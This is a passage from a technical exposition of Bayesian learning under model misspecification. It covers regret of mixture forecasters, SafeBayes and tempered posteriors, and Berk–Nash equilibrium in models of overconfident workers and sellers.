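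The second reason is rare, extreme observations. In Feder and Polyanskiy's example, an observation is zero except with probability 1/(4b²n²), when it is 2bn or −2bn. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1, so nothing looks wrong with the normal model. But with a probability of about 1/(4b²n), one of the n observations is extreme and moves the sample average to 2b or −2b. Every allowed mean is at least b away from this average, which adds about nb²/2 nats to the mixture's loss that a less restricted forecaster could have avoided. Multiplying this extra loss by its probability gives one eighth of a nat, however large n is. Normalized maximum likelihood has the same problem. Their predictor gives most of its weight to an adjusted version of normalized maximum likelihood and a little to a distribution under which the sample average can be far outside the interval.

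Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, calculate what a forecaster loses by mixing only over its own hypotheses. If these are the coin biases from 0.25 to 0.75 and the true bias can be anything, the optimal mixture's regret is 0.3 bits (about 0.2 nats) higher than in the well-specified case. The gap does not grow with the number of flips, and the best prior is the same in both cases. Their formula for the normal class implies that no mixture over the class can achieve Feder and Polyanskiy's optimum when the data may vary arbitrarily little. This appears to answer a question that Feder and Polyanskiy left open.

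One of Vituri and Feder's examples is the rain forecaster's alternating pattern. With the Jeffreys prior, the mixture's regret after 100 days is 2.5 nats, compared with an average of about 2.0 if the days were independent with a rain probability of 0.5. Because exactly half the days are wet, the hypothesis 0.5 is also the best one in hindsight. They contrast this with a process that almost always repeats its last outcome. If all 100 days are wet or all are dry, with equal probability, the best-fitting hypothesis for this process is still 0.5. It loses 69.3 nats while the mixture loses only 2.9, so the mixture's regret is about −66 nats.

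Vituri and Feder also argue that misspecification can make regret grow at a faster rate. In their example, each observation has infinitely many coordinates with normal noise, and the hypotheses set every mean except the first to zero, although the true means can be slightly above zero. The argument doesn't seem to work, because a forecaster that also sets those means to zero makes the same forecasts for those coordinates as the comparator, so they add nothing to its regret. Feder and Polyanskiy, who devised the example, used it only to show that slightly enlarging a class can greatly increase its well-specified regret.

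### Forecasts that use side information

The gap between worst-case and misspecified regret can be much larger when the forecaster sees some side information before each forecast. In Feder and Polyanskiy's example, the forecaster sees a number x between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if x is below a fixed, unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. If the values of x are independent draws, the forecaster soon learns roughly where the threshold is and is seldom unsure of the outcome. But an adversary can always choose x from the range where the threshold might still be, so either outcome is possible in every round and the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

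Recent work studies how much the adversary must be restricted. *Tight Stochastic Sequential Covers for General VC Classes with Unknown i.i.d. Features* (2026) considers hypotheses that divide the possible values of x into two regions and give the outcome 1 a fixed probability in each. If the set of allowed divisions is not too rich and x is drawn independently from an unknown distribution, regret grows only logarithmically, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (2026) studies an intermediate case, in which the adversary chooses a distribution for x each time, but one that is not too concentrated relative to another distribution that the forecaster doesn't know. *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) shows that the best achievable regret against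 an unrestricted adversary stays the same if the choice of x may depend on past outcomes but not on past forecasts.

### A class that defeats every mixture

Mixtures over continuous parameters work because neighbouring hypotheses make similar forecasts, so their prior weight can be combined. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructs an uncountable class of hypotheses whose prior weight can't be combined in this way.

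The data consist of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. The class contains one hypothesis for each infinite sequence of 0s and 1s in which the long-run frequency of 1s is one third. As long as the data have followed its sequence, a hypothesis gives 1 a probability of 1/3 and 0 a probability of 2/3. Once the data depart from that sequence, it forecasts only 2s. The actual data follow one of the sequences exactly.

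The hypothesis built on the actual sequence has an average log-loss of 0.637 nats per symbol. A forecaster that always assigns probability 1/3 to 1 and 2/3 to 0 has the same loss, whichever sequence the data follow, but is not in the class. Ryabko adds two components to this forecaster so that its regret per symbol goes to zero on any data.

A Bayesian mixture over the class does much worse. Suppose its prior weights sequences as if each symbol came from a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3, and the first symbol is a 1. Two thirds of the weight is on hypotheses whose sequence starts with 0. They made the same forecast for the first symbol as the others, so they haven't lost any weight, but they now forecast a 2. The mixture therefore gives 2 a probability of 2/3. When the 2 fails to appear, these hypotheses are eliminated, but the new symbol splits the remaining ones in the same way,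 so the mixture gives 2 a probability of 2/3 after each 1 and 1/3 after each 0.

These mistaken forecasts add an average of 0.637 nats per symbol, which doubles the loss. After 100 symbols, the mixture's total loss is about 127 nats, compared with 64 for the simple forecaster. Giving each of the three symbols a probability of 1/3 every time would have given a loss of 110 nats.

Ryabko proves that for every prior over this class, the mixture's regret grows linearly on some sequence. This is because the number of typical ways for a sequence to begin grows exponentially with length, and the prior has to divide its weight among them.

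This can't happen in a countable class if every hypothesis has positive weight, because the regret against a hypothesis with weight w is at most the constant ln(1/w). The constant may be enormous for a hypothesis with very little weight, but the regret per symbol still goes to zero.

Ryabko notes that general non-Bayesian ways of combining predictors, such as choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data, also seem to fail on this class. A successful forecaster has to come from outside the class.

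*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) proves the opposite for the realizable case, where the truth is in the class. Some mixture of countably many hypotheses then achieves the best possible worst-case loss per symbol in the long run, with no conditions on the class. Ryabko therefore recommends a class large enough to contain the truth, even if this raises the worst-case loss. In the example, adding the 1/3 coin as a hypothesis with a weight of one per cent would limit the regret against it to 4.6 nats. The advice is harder to follow when the environment takes more computation than the agent has.

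A large class can also make the task impossible for any forecaster. Ryabko's *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction Problem* (2010) compares the class of all finite-memory processes with the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time. Some forecaster does as well in the long run as the best finite-memory process, whatever the data. No forecaster can do this for the stationary class, although there is one that learns every stationary process when the data come from such a process.

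### Good scores and bad decisions

Suppose someone uses the original rain forecaster to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it counts as a loss of 0.55 and getting wet as a loss of 1, so it is worth carrying when the probability of rain is above 0.55. The mixture forecasts 0.5 on every wet day and 0.58 on every dry day. Over 100 days, its user gets wet on the 50 wet days and carries the umbrella on the 50 dry days, for a total loss of 77.5. Someone who trusted only the 0.7 hypothesis would always carry the umbrella and lose 55, while someone who trusted only the 0.3 hypothesis would never carry it and lose 50. The mixture's log-loss regret is never more than 0.34 nats, but the extra loss from its decisions, compared with never carrying the umbrella, grows by 27.5 every 100 days.

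Hutter proves that this can't continue in the realizable case. If each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and L is the expected total loss for someone who knows the true probabilities, someone using the mixture expects to lose at most D + √(4LD + D²) more, where D is at most ln(1/w(μ)). If the true probability of rain were 0.3 every day, L would be 30 after 100 days and the expected extra loss would be at most about 10. The proof relies on the mixture's forecasts being close to the true probabilities on most days, which makes decisions based on them nearly optimal. For a misspecified forecaster, low regret means only that its log-loss is close to that of its best hypothesis, and its forecasts may be far from the true probabilities.

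The hypothesis with the lowest log-loss may also be a poor guide to action. Suppose one hypothesis gives the actual weather a probability of 0.5 every day, and another gives it 0.999 on 80 days out of 100 and 0.001 on the other 20. The second is right on 80% of days, but its 20 confident mistakes raise its log-loss to 138 nats, against 69 for the first. A Bayesian mixture of the two therefore ends up with almost all its weight on the first hypothesis, which never distinguishes one day from another.

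*Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds* (2026) reports a similar conflict in a small experiment with synthetic data. Training a linear model on log-loss led to the best decisions when the model was correctly specified, but when it was misspecified, another training loss led to better decisions even though its forecasts had a worse log-loss. The experiment used only two data-generating processes, and the paper claims no general advantage for the alternative loss.

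Low regret also doesn't measure how well the agent predicts the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose a commuter has two hypotheses, both of which say that the bus is late half the time. Under the first, the train is late 10 per cent of the time, and under the second, 90 per cent. The commuter gives the second a weight of 0.9 and so always takes the bus. Both hypotheses give the same probability to everything the commuter sees, so the weights never change and the log-loss regret is exactly zero, even if the train is almost always on time. Hutter's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that actions don't affect the data, as in the umbrella example, where the owner finds out whether it rained either way. The commuter finds out about the train only by taking it, and a hypothesis gains no weight for the time that acting on it would have saved.

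## A regression in which more data does not lead to the best model

Berk's theorem describes where a misspecified agent's beliefs end up, and the log-loss bound limits how bad its forecasts can be before then. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found an ordinary-looking regression problem in which the agent forecasts very well, as measured by log loss, while its beliefs move away from the best hypothesis. The agent eventually recovers, but this takes longer when it considers more hypotheses.

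### Half the data points have no noise

The main experiment is a regression with 50 explanatory variables, or covariates, but only four of them affect the outcome y:

y = 0.1 · (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + noise.

The agent doesn't know how many covariates it needs. It considers 51 submodels, one for each p from 0 to 50, where submodel p uses the first p covariates. Its prior favours the smaller submodels. In every submodel, the noise is normally distributed with an unknown variance that is the same for all data points.

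This last assumption is the agent's only mistake. A fair coin determines the type of each data point. If it lands heads, all the covariates and the outcome are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the covariates are independent standard normal variables and the noise has a variance of 1/20. The best hypothesis in the class has the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average over both types. (The KL divergence from a noiseless point to any normal distribution is infinite, so "best" here means having the lowest expected log-loss.)

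The agent predicted poorly even though the noiseless points lie exactly on the true regression function. In the first 100 observations, its expected squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the 0.025 that the best hypothesis achieves, and higher than the 0.045 from always predicting zero. The posterior shifted towards submodels with more and more irrelevant covariates, and the agent underestimated its own errors.

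The agent slowly recovered as the sample grew, but recovery took much longer when Grünwald and van Ommen gave it 100 covariates instead of 50. They ran a control experiment in which every point had a noise variance of 1/40, so the model was correct. The standard Bayesian agent did very well in that experiment, and the 50 extra covariates made practically no difference.

Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they designed the data to cause trouble, but the effect doesn't depend on every detail. In their longer 2014 version of the paper, it persists on a smaller scale if the easy points have a little noise. One standard prior protected the agent when half the points were easy, but not when the share was higher. Rianne de Heide later found similar overfitting with data on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

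### Mixtures that predict better than any of their parts

Bad hypotheses can combine into a good forecast. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent's hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The best single hypothesis is 0.6, and the other two fit far worse. But an agent that divides its belief equally between 0.1 and 0.9 forecasts heads with probability 0.5, which is the true probability.

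This works for only one toss. Like the earlier agent that allowed only 0.25 and 0.75, this one cannot keep its belief evenly divided, and after a single head its forecast is 0.82, much worse than 0.6. The example therefore shows only that a mixture can lie outside the class and closer to the truth than any member. For the problem to last, the hypotheses must keep making different predictions about new data even when they give similar probabilities to the old data.

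Regression with many covariates makes this possible. Of the first 60 observations, about 30 are noisy, and a submodel with 50 coefficients can fit all of them closely in many different ways. Each of these fits implies very little noise. At the next easy point, where all the covariates are zero, they all predict an outcome near zero, so the mixture's forecast is narrow and accurate. At the next noisy point their predictions differ, so the mixture's forecast is spread out. Each hypothesis has the same noise level everywhere, but their mixture has little variance at the easy points and more at the noisy ones, as the data do.

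An example with invented numbers shows why this raises the likelihood. Suppose each hypothesis in the mixture has a noise variance of 0.0025, a tenth of the best hypothesis's 0.025. Suppose also that at noisy points the hypotheses disagree enough to bring the mixture's variance back up to 0.025, and that the mixture's centre has an average squared deviation of 0.025 from the true function.

- At an easy point, the mixture's log-loss is ½ ln 10, or 1.15 nats, lower than the best hypothesis's.
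- At a noisy point, it is 0.025/(2 × 0.025), or 0.5 nats, higher.
- Averaged over both types, it is about 0.33 nats lower, although the squared error is 50 per cent higher.

On its own, a typical member of this mixture would predict much worse than the best hypothesis, with a log-loss about 17 nats higher at each noisy point.

A submodel's posterior weight depends on the probability that its mixture of hypotheses assigned to the data so far. The four-covariate submodel soon concentrates near the best hypothesis, so its mixture loses the benefit of disagreement among hypotheses. The larger submodels keep that benefit and gain weight. In this class, low log-loss normally goes with low squared error, but this link holds for individual hypotheses, not for mixtures of them.

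Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecaster with a lower log-loss can compress the data into fewer bits. In the run they plotted, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 observations. If the best hypothesis had generated the data, the ratio of the probability the mixture gave the data to the probability the best hypothesis gave it would have an expected value of 1, so the chance of a lead of at least 30 nats would be at most e⁻³⁰, about one in ten trillion. An agent could in principle notice such a lead and conclude that its model is wrong.

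Misspecification is "benign" in their terminology if no mixture fits better than the best single hypothesis, and "bad" otherwise. A convex class can only have the benign kind, because every mixture of its members is already in the class. The regression class is not convex, because the average of two normal distributions with different means is not normal and can even have two peaks. It looks convex because the average of two sets of coefficients is another set of coefficients.

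### When Berk's theorem takes effect

None of this contradicts Berk's theorem, which describes the limit of infinite data. With at most 50 covariates, the class has finitely many parameters, so a later consistency theorem by De Blasi and Walker implies that the posterior eventually concentrates on the best hypothesis, as Grünwald and van Ommen explain in their supplementary material. But Berk's proof requires the law of large numbers to work for all hypotheses at once, which takes far more data when 50 coefficients can adapt to the noise.

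In the main experiment, the mixture's advantage in log-loss disappeared suddenly at about 100 observations. This is probably because the data then included about 50 noisy points, one for each covariate, and a submodel could no longer pass close to all of them. In a variant with a fixed noise variance, the estimated coefficients were still useless with fewer than 300 observations.

With an unlimited number of covariates, the agent may never settle on the best model. Berk's theorem no longer applies, because it requires the parameters to fit into a closed and bounded set of finite dimension. De Blasi and Walker's weaker condition also fails. It requires that small balls of similar hypotheses can cover the class and that the balls' prior weights, each raised to a certain power below one half, have a finite sum. Grünwald and van Ommen prove, for a fixed noise variance, that this sum is infinite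 because the prior spreads its weight over too many balls. This removes the guarantee that the agent will recover, but it doesn't prove that the agent never does. Grünwald and van Ommen infer permanent failure from the slower recovery with 100 covariates.

### A classifier that never recovers

Grünwald and Langford give a proof for a more artificial problem in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, first published in 2004 and extended in 2007. In their problem, an agent predicts a label of 0 or 1 using an infinite list of classifiers. The agent turns each classifier into a hypothesis by assuming that the classifier errs with some fixed probability, independently of the input.

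One classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time. All the others are wrong about 36 per cent of the time. They are all correct on the easy examples, which make up 28 per cent of the total, and each guesses at random, independently of the others, on the rest.

About 0.72m of the first m examples are hard. Among roughly 2^(0.72m) bad classifiers, at least one probably labels all of them correctly by chance. If the prior weight of the kth classifier falls only slightly faster than 1/k, this lucky classifier has a prior weight of about 2^(−0.72m). It gives the labels a probability close to one, so multiplying by that probability barely reduces its weight. The good classifier gives the labels a probability of about 2^(−mH), where H is the entropy of a 20 per cent error rate, 0.722 bits. The lucky classifier ends up with the larger posterior weight if the share of hard examples is even slightly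 below 72.2 per cent.

When a classifier with a perfect record fails, another with a perfect record takes its place, as in Shalizi's example of repeating sequences. The agent's error rate stays close to 36 per cent at all large sample sizes, even if the agent started out 99 per cent sure of the good classifier. That is 16 percentage points above the good classifier's error rate, the largest gap this construction can produce. If the prior weights fall like 1/k² instead, the largest gap is about 2 points.

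Grünwald and Langford also give a rule that finds the good classifier by minimizing the observed error rate plus √((ln(1/w) + ln m)/(2m)), where w is the classifier's prior weight. For the lucky classifier, this penalty alone approaches 0.5, while the good classifier's total approaches 0.2. Adding all mixtures to the class would make the posterior converge, but possibly to a hypothesis that classifies worse than the best original classifier. Grünwald and Langford concede that Bayesians seldom turn yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities this way. With decision trees, for example, they usually allow each branch its own error rate, which avoids the misspecification but makes the class much larger.

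### Making the data count for less

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is the tempered posterior, with a power η between 0 and 1:

w(ν | x, η) ∝ w(ν) · ν(x)^η.

A power of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. They explain that tempering can do more than slow the agent's learning because, for a small enough η, it is the same as applying Bayes' rule to a different class that contains the truth.

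This class is constructed by dividing each hypothesis's probability for an outcome by the best hypothesis's, raising that ratio to the power η, and multiplying the result by the outcome's true probability. The best hypothesis becomes the true distribution, because its ratio is always 1. When the agent updates on this new class, the factors shared by all hypotheses cancel, leaving the tempered posterior.

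However, the new probabilities must not add up to more than 1. In the earlier example of the fair coin with hypotheses 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, η = 1 turns the hypothesis 0.1 into a probability of 0.5 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.08 for heads and 0.5 × 0.9/0.4 = 1.13 for tails, which is impossible. With η = 0.5, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.75, which add up to 0.95, and one can assign the missing 0.05 to an imaginary outcome that never happens. For this coin, any η up to about 0.64 works. Since the new class then contains the truth, no mixture of its members can fit better than the best one, and the usual convergence theorems for correct models apply.

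The agent can't calculate this limit, because it depends on the true distribution. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012, estimates a suitable power from the data:

1. Choose a grid of powers. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each power, go through the data in order and calculate the tempered posterior from the observations so far.
3. Score the next observation by the average log-loss of the individual hypotheses, weighted by this posterior.
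4. Choose the power with the lowest total score.

The third step is important because it penalizes the agent for spreading its belief over bad hypotheses, whereas scoring the mixture would reward this. If the agent gives the hypotheses 0.1 and 0.9 equal weight, the mixture's log-loss on a fair coin is 0.69, slightly better than the 0.71 of the hypothesis 0.6, but the average of the two hypotheses' separate losses is 1.20. Grünwald and van Ommen also tried choosing η by the mixture's log-loss, the standard Bayesian way to set such a quantity, and it failed badly. A second version of SafeBayes scores the single hypothesis with the posterior's average parameters. It usually had a lower squared error than the first version, but overestimated its own errors.

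Both versions quickly found the four-covariate submodel. They needed about twice as many observations as in the control experiment to reach the same squared error, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. Increasing the number of covariates to 100 hardly affected either version. Common non-Bayesian methods for choosing a submodel, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data.

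### What the repair costs

When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes in the main experiment. In theory, a power of η makes the posterior take about 1/η times as much data to concentrate. But when the agent had to use all 50 covariates, SafeBayes had a lower squared error than standard Bayes even with the correct noise model, because typical coefficients under the prior were much larger than the true ones. When Grünwald and van Ommen drew the true coefficients from the prior, SafeBayes still usually chose a power of 1/2 or 1/4, but standard Bayes did as well or slightly better.

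SafeBayes also has to recalculate the posterior for every power on the grid after every observation, and the power it chooses depends on the order of the data even when the order means nothing. The proof that it converges to the best hypothesis assumes a fixed limit on the likelihood ratios between hypotheses, which does not hold for normal distributions. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. An agent that cares only about log-loss should not use SafeBayes, because hypercompression improves log-loss.

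Later work has narrowed the expected benefits of tempering. According to *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026), tempered and ordinary posteriors concentrate on the same hypotheses whenever both converge. The power affects the limit only if the conditions for convergence fail at a power of 1 but hold at some smaller value. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a similar result for forecasts, which approach those of the maximum-likelihood estimate whatever the power. In the regression with 50 covariates, tempering therefore speeds up a recovery that would happen anyway. It might be needed for recovery only if the number of covariates is unlimited.

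Many statisticians now also use tempering to correct the width of credible intervals. A power of one half gives the correct width for the clerk who writes down every coin flip twice. But *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) points out that a single power cannot in general correct the intervals for all parameters. Suppose a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for two independent measurements, but their true standard deviations are 2 and 1/2. The interval for the first mean needs a power of 1/4, and the interval for the second needs a power of 4. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026) derives a formula for a compromise power, which tends to reduce overconfidence in numerical examples.

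Choosing the power remains difficult. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) selects it by checking whether data simulated from the tempered posterior resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this cannot work in the standard normal regression model. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result for every power, and if it is unknown, a standard prior makes the choice of power independent of the data. *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) reduces the performance lost to unnecessary caution when an agent searches for the maximum of an unknown function. The power it uses tends to 1 if the model is correct and to a lower value otherwise.

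The agent could instead fix its model by letting the noise vary with the covariates. Grünwald and van Ommen think it should if the aim is to understand the data, and they suggest treating a low power from SafeBayes as a warning that the model needs revision. They defend tempering for models that are plainly wrong but still contain a good predictor, such as spam filters that treat the words of a message as independent.

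## An overconfident worker whose effort shapes the evidence

The learners so far could only watch, since nothing they believed changed the coin flips, the weather or the regression data. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study someone whose beliefs do change the data. In a version that Esponda and Pouzo simplify, a worker chooses an effort a in each period and then sees her output:

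output = (ability + a) · θ + noise.

Here θ is the unknown return, which determines how much output an extra unit of effort yields, and the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The true ability and the true return are both 1. The worker is certain that her ability is 2, and no evidence can change that. Her prior covers every return from 0 to some limit above 1, but none of her hypotheses combines the true return with the true ability.

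The worker chooses effort a to maximize expected output minus a²/2, the disutility of effort. A small increase in effort raises output at rate θ and disutility at rate a, so she sets her effort equal to the return θ she believes in. If she starts with the correct belief that the return is 1, she chooses the optimal effort of 1. She then expects an output of 3 but gets 2 on average. Since she can't doubt her ability, she attributes the shortfall to the return, and a return of 2/3 would explain her average output. She cuts her effort to 2/3, and her output falls by more than she expects.

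| Effort | Output she expects | Average output | Return that would explain it | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.667 | 1.778 | 1.667 | 0.625 | 1.444 |
| 0.625 | 1.641 | 1.625 | 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

The table assumes that she keeps each effort level long enough for the noise to average out. In the model she revises her effort every period, so her belief moves more gradually, but it converges to the same value.

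She earns less only because she adjusts her effort in response to what she learns, which Heidhues and colleagues call self-defeating learning. If her employer had fixed her effort at 1, her belief about the return would still have fallen to 0.667, but she would have kept earning 1.5.

### A divergence that depends on the action

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared difference between their means. At effort a, the divergence of a hypothesized return θ from the truth is therefore

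K(θ, a) = ½ ((2 + a)θ − (1 + a))².

The divergence is zero at θ = (1 + a)/(2 + a), so the best-fitting return rises with effort, from 0.5 at zero effort towards 1 as effort grows. The true return has a divergence of ½ at every effort because, combined with an ability of 2, it predicts one unit too much output. After 20 periods at a constant effort, the odds of the true return relative to the best-fitting one have typically fallen by a factor of about 22,000.

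If the worker's effort varies, the divergence of a hypothesis is the average of its divergences at each effort level, weighted by how often the worker chooses that level, as in the earlier example of the agent that could flip either of two coins.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use this averaged divergence to define a resting point for agents like the worker. A probability distribution over actions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

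- Every action with positive probability is optimal under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to hypotheses with the smallest average divergence, where the average is taken over the same distribution of actions.

An effort of about 0.618 meets both conditions. If the worker believes the return is 0.618, the optimal effort is 0.618, and at that effort the best-fitting return is 1.618/2.618, which is again 0.618. The exact effort is (√5 − 1)/2, the only positive solution of a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), or a² + a − 1 = 0.

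The worker never mixes several efforts in equilibrium, because any mixture has a single best-fitting return and any return has a single optimal effort. Other cost functions can produce several equilibria, but not if marginal cost rises at a constant or increasing rate.

### When learning does harm

The result depends on how ability enters the model. Suppose output were ability × effort × return. A worker who believed in an ability of 2 and a return of 1 would begin with an effort of 2, which is too high. She would then learn that the return was ½, conclude correctly that each unit of effort yields 2 × ½ = 1, and cut her effort to the optimal 1. Her two errors cancel because ability and return affect output only through their product. Heidhues and colleagues prove that long-run behaviour is optimal for every misjudgment of ability only if the problem is equivalent to one like this, in which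 the data cannot separate the two unknowns. Here that failure of identification helps the worker, although it usually makes learning harder.

In their other main example, output is ability plus an external condition, minus a loss that grows with the gap between the action and that condition. A policymaker who must adapt a drug policy to the state of the population faces roughly this problem. Suppose that the loss is 0.9 times the gap, apart from some rounding near zero, and that the policymaker overrates their own ability by 1. If they start with the right policy and cannot change it, they come to underestimate the condition by about 0.53. If they can change it, they underestimate the condition by about 10 and lose about 9 per period. With a loss of only 0.5 times the gap, the error would be about 2 and the loss about 1. The error is larger when the loss is steeper because the same gap lowers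 output more, and the policymaker takes the lower output as further evidence that the condition is worse.

Underrating one's ability by 1 is much less harmful in this example. The policymaker becomes too optimistic about the condition, but the resulting mistakes lower output, which pulls the belief back. With the steeper loss, the error is about 0.53 and the policymaker loses 0.47 per period. This asymmetry doesn't carry over to the worker. If she believes her ability is 0.5, her belief about the return first rises to 1.33 and then falls back to 1.28, and she loses 0.039 per period. If she believes it is 1.5, she settles at 0.78 and loses only 0.024.

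Overconfidence can also make the worker give up too soon. Suppose she could take another job that pays 1.45. She should stay, since she would earn 1.5 with the right effort. At first she expects to earn 2.5, but once she believes the return is below about 0.627, she expects less than 1.45 and leaves. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that overconfident people may therefore switch tasks too often.

*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the theory. Overconfident participants formed increasingly mistaken beliefs about an external factor, and letting them experiment was sometimes counterproductive.

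### Why behaviour that settles must settle on an equilibrium

Berk–Nash equilibrium is defined without reference to time. A theorem justifies it by showing that if an agent updates its beliefs and acts in every period, and its actions converge, they converge to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo outline a proof for an agent that maximizes its expected payoff one period at a time.

Suppose the actions converge to a*. In the long run, nearly all the data come from a* or actions very close to it, so the average divergence of each hypothesis approaches its divergence at a*. By a version of Berk's theorem for such data, the posterior weight of a closed set of hypotheses goes to zero if the set contains no best-fitting hypothesis for a*.

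The agent's beliefs need not converge, because several hypotheses may fit equally well. But there is always an infinite sequence of dates along which they converge to some belief μ*. μ* gives weight only to best-fitting hypotheses, so the second condition for equilibrium holds. At each of those dates, the agent's action was optimal under its current belief. Expected payoffs change continuously with actions and beliefs, so a* must be optimal under μ*, which is the first condition.

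A patient agent might accept a lower immediate payoff to learn something useful for later. Esponda and Pouzo show that this makes no difference if all the best-fitting hypotheses agree about the results of the actions the agent keeps taking. More data from those actions then cannot change its belief, so their only benefit is the immediate payoff. They are also the best actions for the long run, so no other action can offer a higher immediate payoff.

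The theorem does not show that actions converge, and for some agents they never do. Heidhues and colleagues prove that the overconfident worker's actions converge with probability one if effort and the return are bounded. They do this by repeatedly narrowing the range of beliefs she can hold in the long run. Suppose her effort cannot exceed 3. The best fit to any mixture of efforts lies between the best fits to the lowest and the highest, so her belief must eventually lie within, or arbitrarily close to, the range from 0.5 to 0.8. Her effort equals her belief, so it must eventually lie there too. Efforts in that range lead to beliefs between 0.6 and 0.643, and efforts in this narrower range lead to beliefs between 0.615 and 0.622. Repeating this step shrinks the range to the single point 0.618.

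Showing that the noise averages out is difficult because each period's effort depends on all the earlier noise. The proof also covers a patient worker, under some further conditions. Because output is linear in the return, she can treat each period's output as a noisy measurement of the return. She therefore becomes certain of some value for it whatever efforts she chooses, and she gains less and less from experimenting.

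### Which equilibria can be reached

An agent with several equilibria may end up in any of them or in none. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) study which of these happens when the agent has finitely many actions and outcomes.

In one of their examples, a seller can charge 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7, but the seller believes they are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so they fit equally well. A price of 5 is best under the higher range, which makes it a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and the only one. But under the lower range, a price of 4 is better.

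While the seller charges 5, each sale multiplies the odds in favour of the higher range by 5/3 and each refusal divides them by 5/3. The log odds follow a random walk without drift, like those of the agent that allowed only coin biases of 0.25 and 0.75. Eventually the seller considers the lower range more likely and cuts the price. The seller can therefore never settle at the only equilibrium.

A stricter condition, called uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium, rules out this problem. It requires an action to be the only optimal one under every belief over the hypotheses that fit best when the agent takes that action. The seller's price of 5 doesn't meet this condition because it is optimal under only some of these beliefs.

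An action a is uniformly stable if an agent whose prior puts enough weight near the best-fitting hypotheses for a will very probably settle on a. Formally, for every κ between 0 and 1 there is an ε > 0 such that the agent's actions converge to a with probability at least 1 − κ, under any optimal policy, whenever the prior gives weight above 1 − ε to hypotheses whose predictions for a are within ε of a best-fitting hypothesis's.

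Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the uniformly strict equilibria are exactly the uniformly stable actions. Suppose first that a is uniformly strict. Then a is better than every other action by some margin under all best-fitting beliefs, and so also under nearby beliefs. Under these nearby beliefs, the agent also expects to gain very little from experimenting, so even a patient agent takes a. The resulting data favour the best-fitting hypotheses on average, and an unlucky run seldom moves the belief far enough to change the action.

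Conversely, if a is not uniformly strict, some other action is at least as good under one of the best-fitting hypotheses. An agent that starts out certain of that hypothesis never changes its belief and can take the other action forever.

Stability guarantees convergence only from nearby beliefs. In another example, a central bank chooses between pegging its currency to the dollar and letting it float. It knows that speculators never attack a floating currency, and it believes that the chance of an attack on a pegged one is either 10 per cent, the true figure, or 90 per cent. The bank is also mistaken about how often the economy booms, but pegging is still a uniformly strict equilibrium and brings more than twice the average payoff of floating. But if the bank starts out confident enough in the 90 per cent figure, it never pegs the currency and so never learns how rare attacks on a pegged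 currency are.

If the agent believes, rightly or wrongly, that its actions have no effect on outcomes, then each uniformly strict equilibrium has a positive chance of being reached from any prior that gives weight to all the agent's hypotheses. The agent draws the same conclusion from an outcome whatever action preceded it, so a suitable run of outcomes can bring its belief close to any of these equilibria.

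The same can hold for the best and worst outcomes when effort matters. Fudenberg and colleagues describe an agent that chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2, with true chances of success of 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. Success pays an amount equal to the effort, and effort costs half its amount, so the average payoffs are 0, 0 and 0.8. The agent believes the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, all shifted by its unknown skill, which can raise or lower them by at most 1/4. It therefore underestimates how much effort improves the chance of success.

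At an effort of 2, the agent concludes that it is skilled and keeps working hard. At an effort of 0, it succeeds 1/12 of the time, which exactly matches the lowest possible skill. With that skill, it would succeed only 5/12 of the time at an effort of 2 and lose 1/6 on average, so it keeps its effort at 0. Both efforts are uniformly strict equilibria, and an agent with any full-support prior has a positive chance of ending up at either one.

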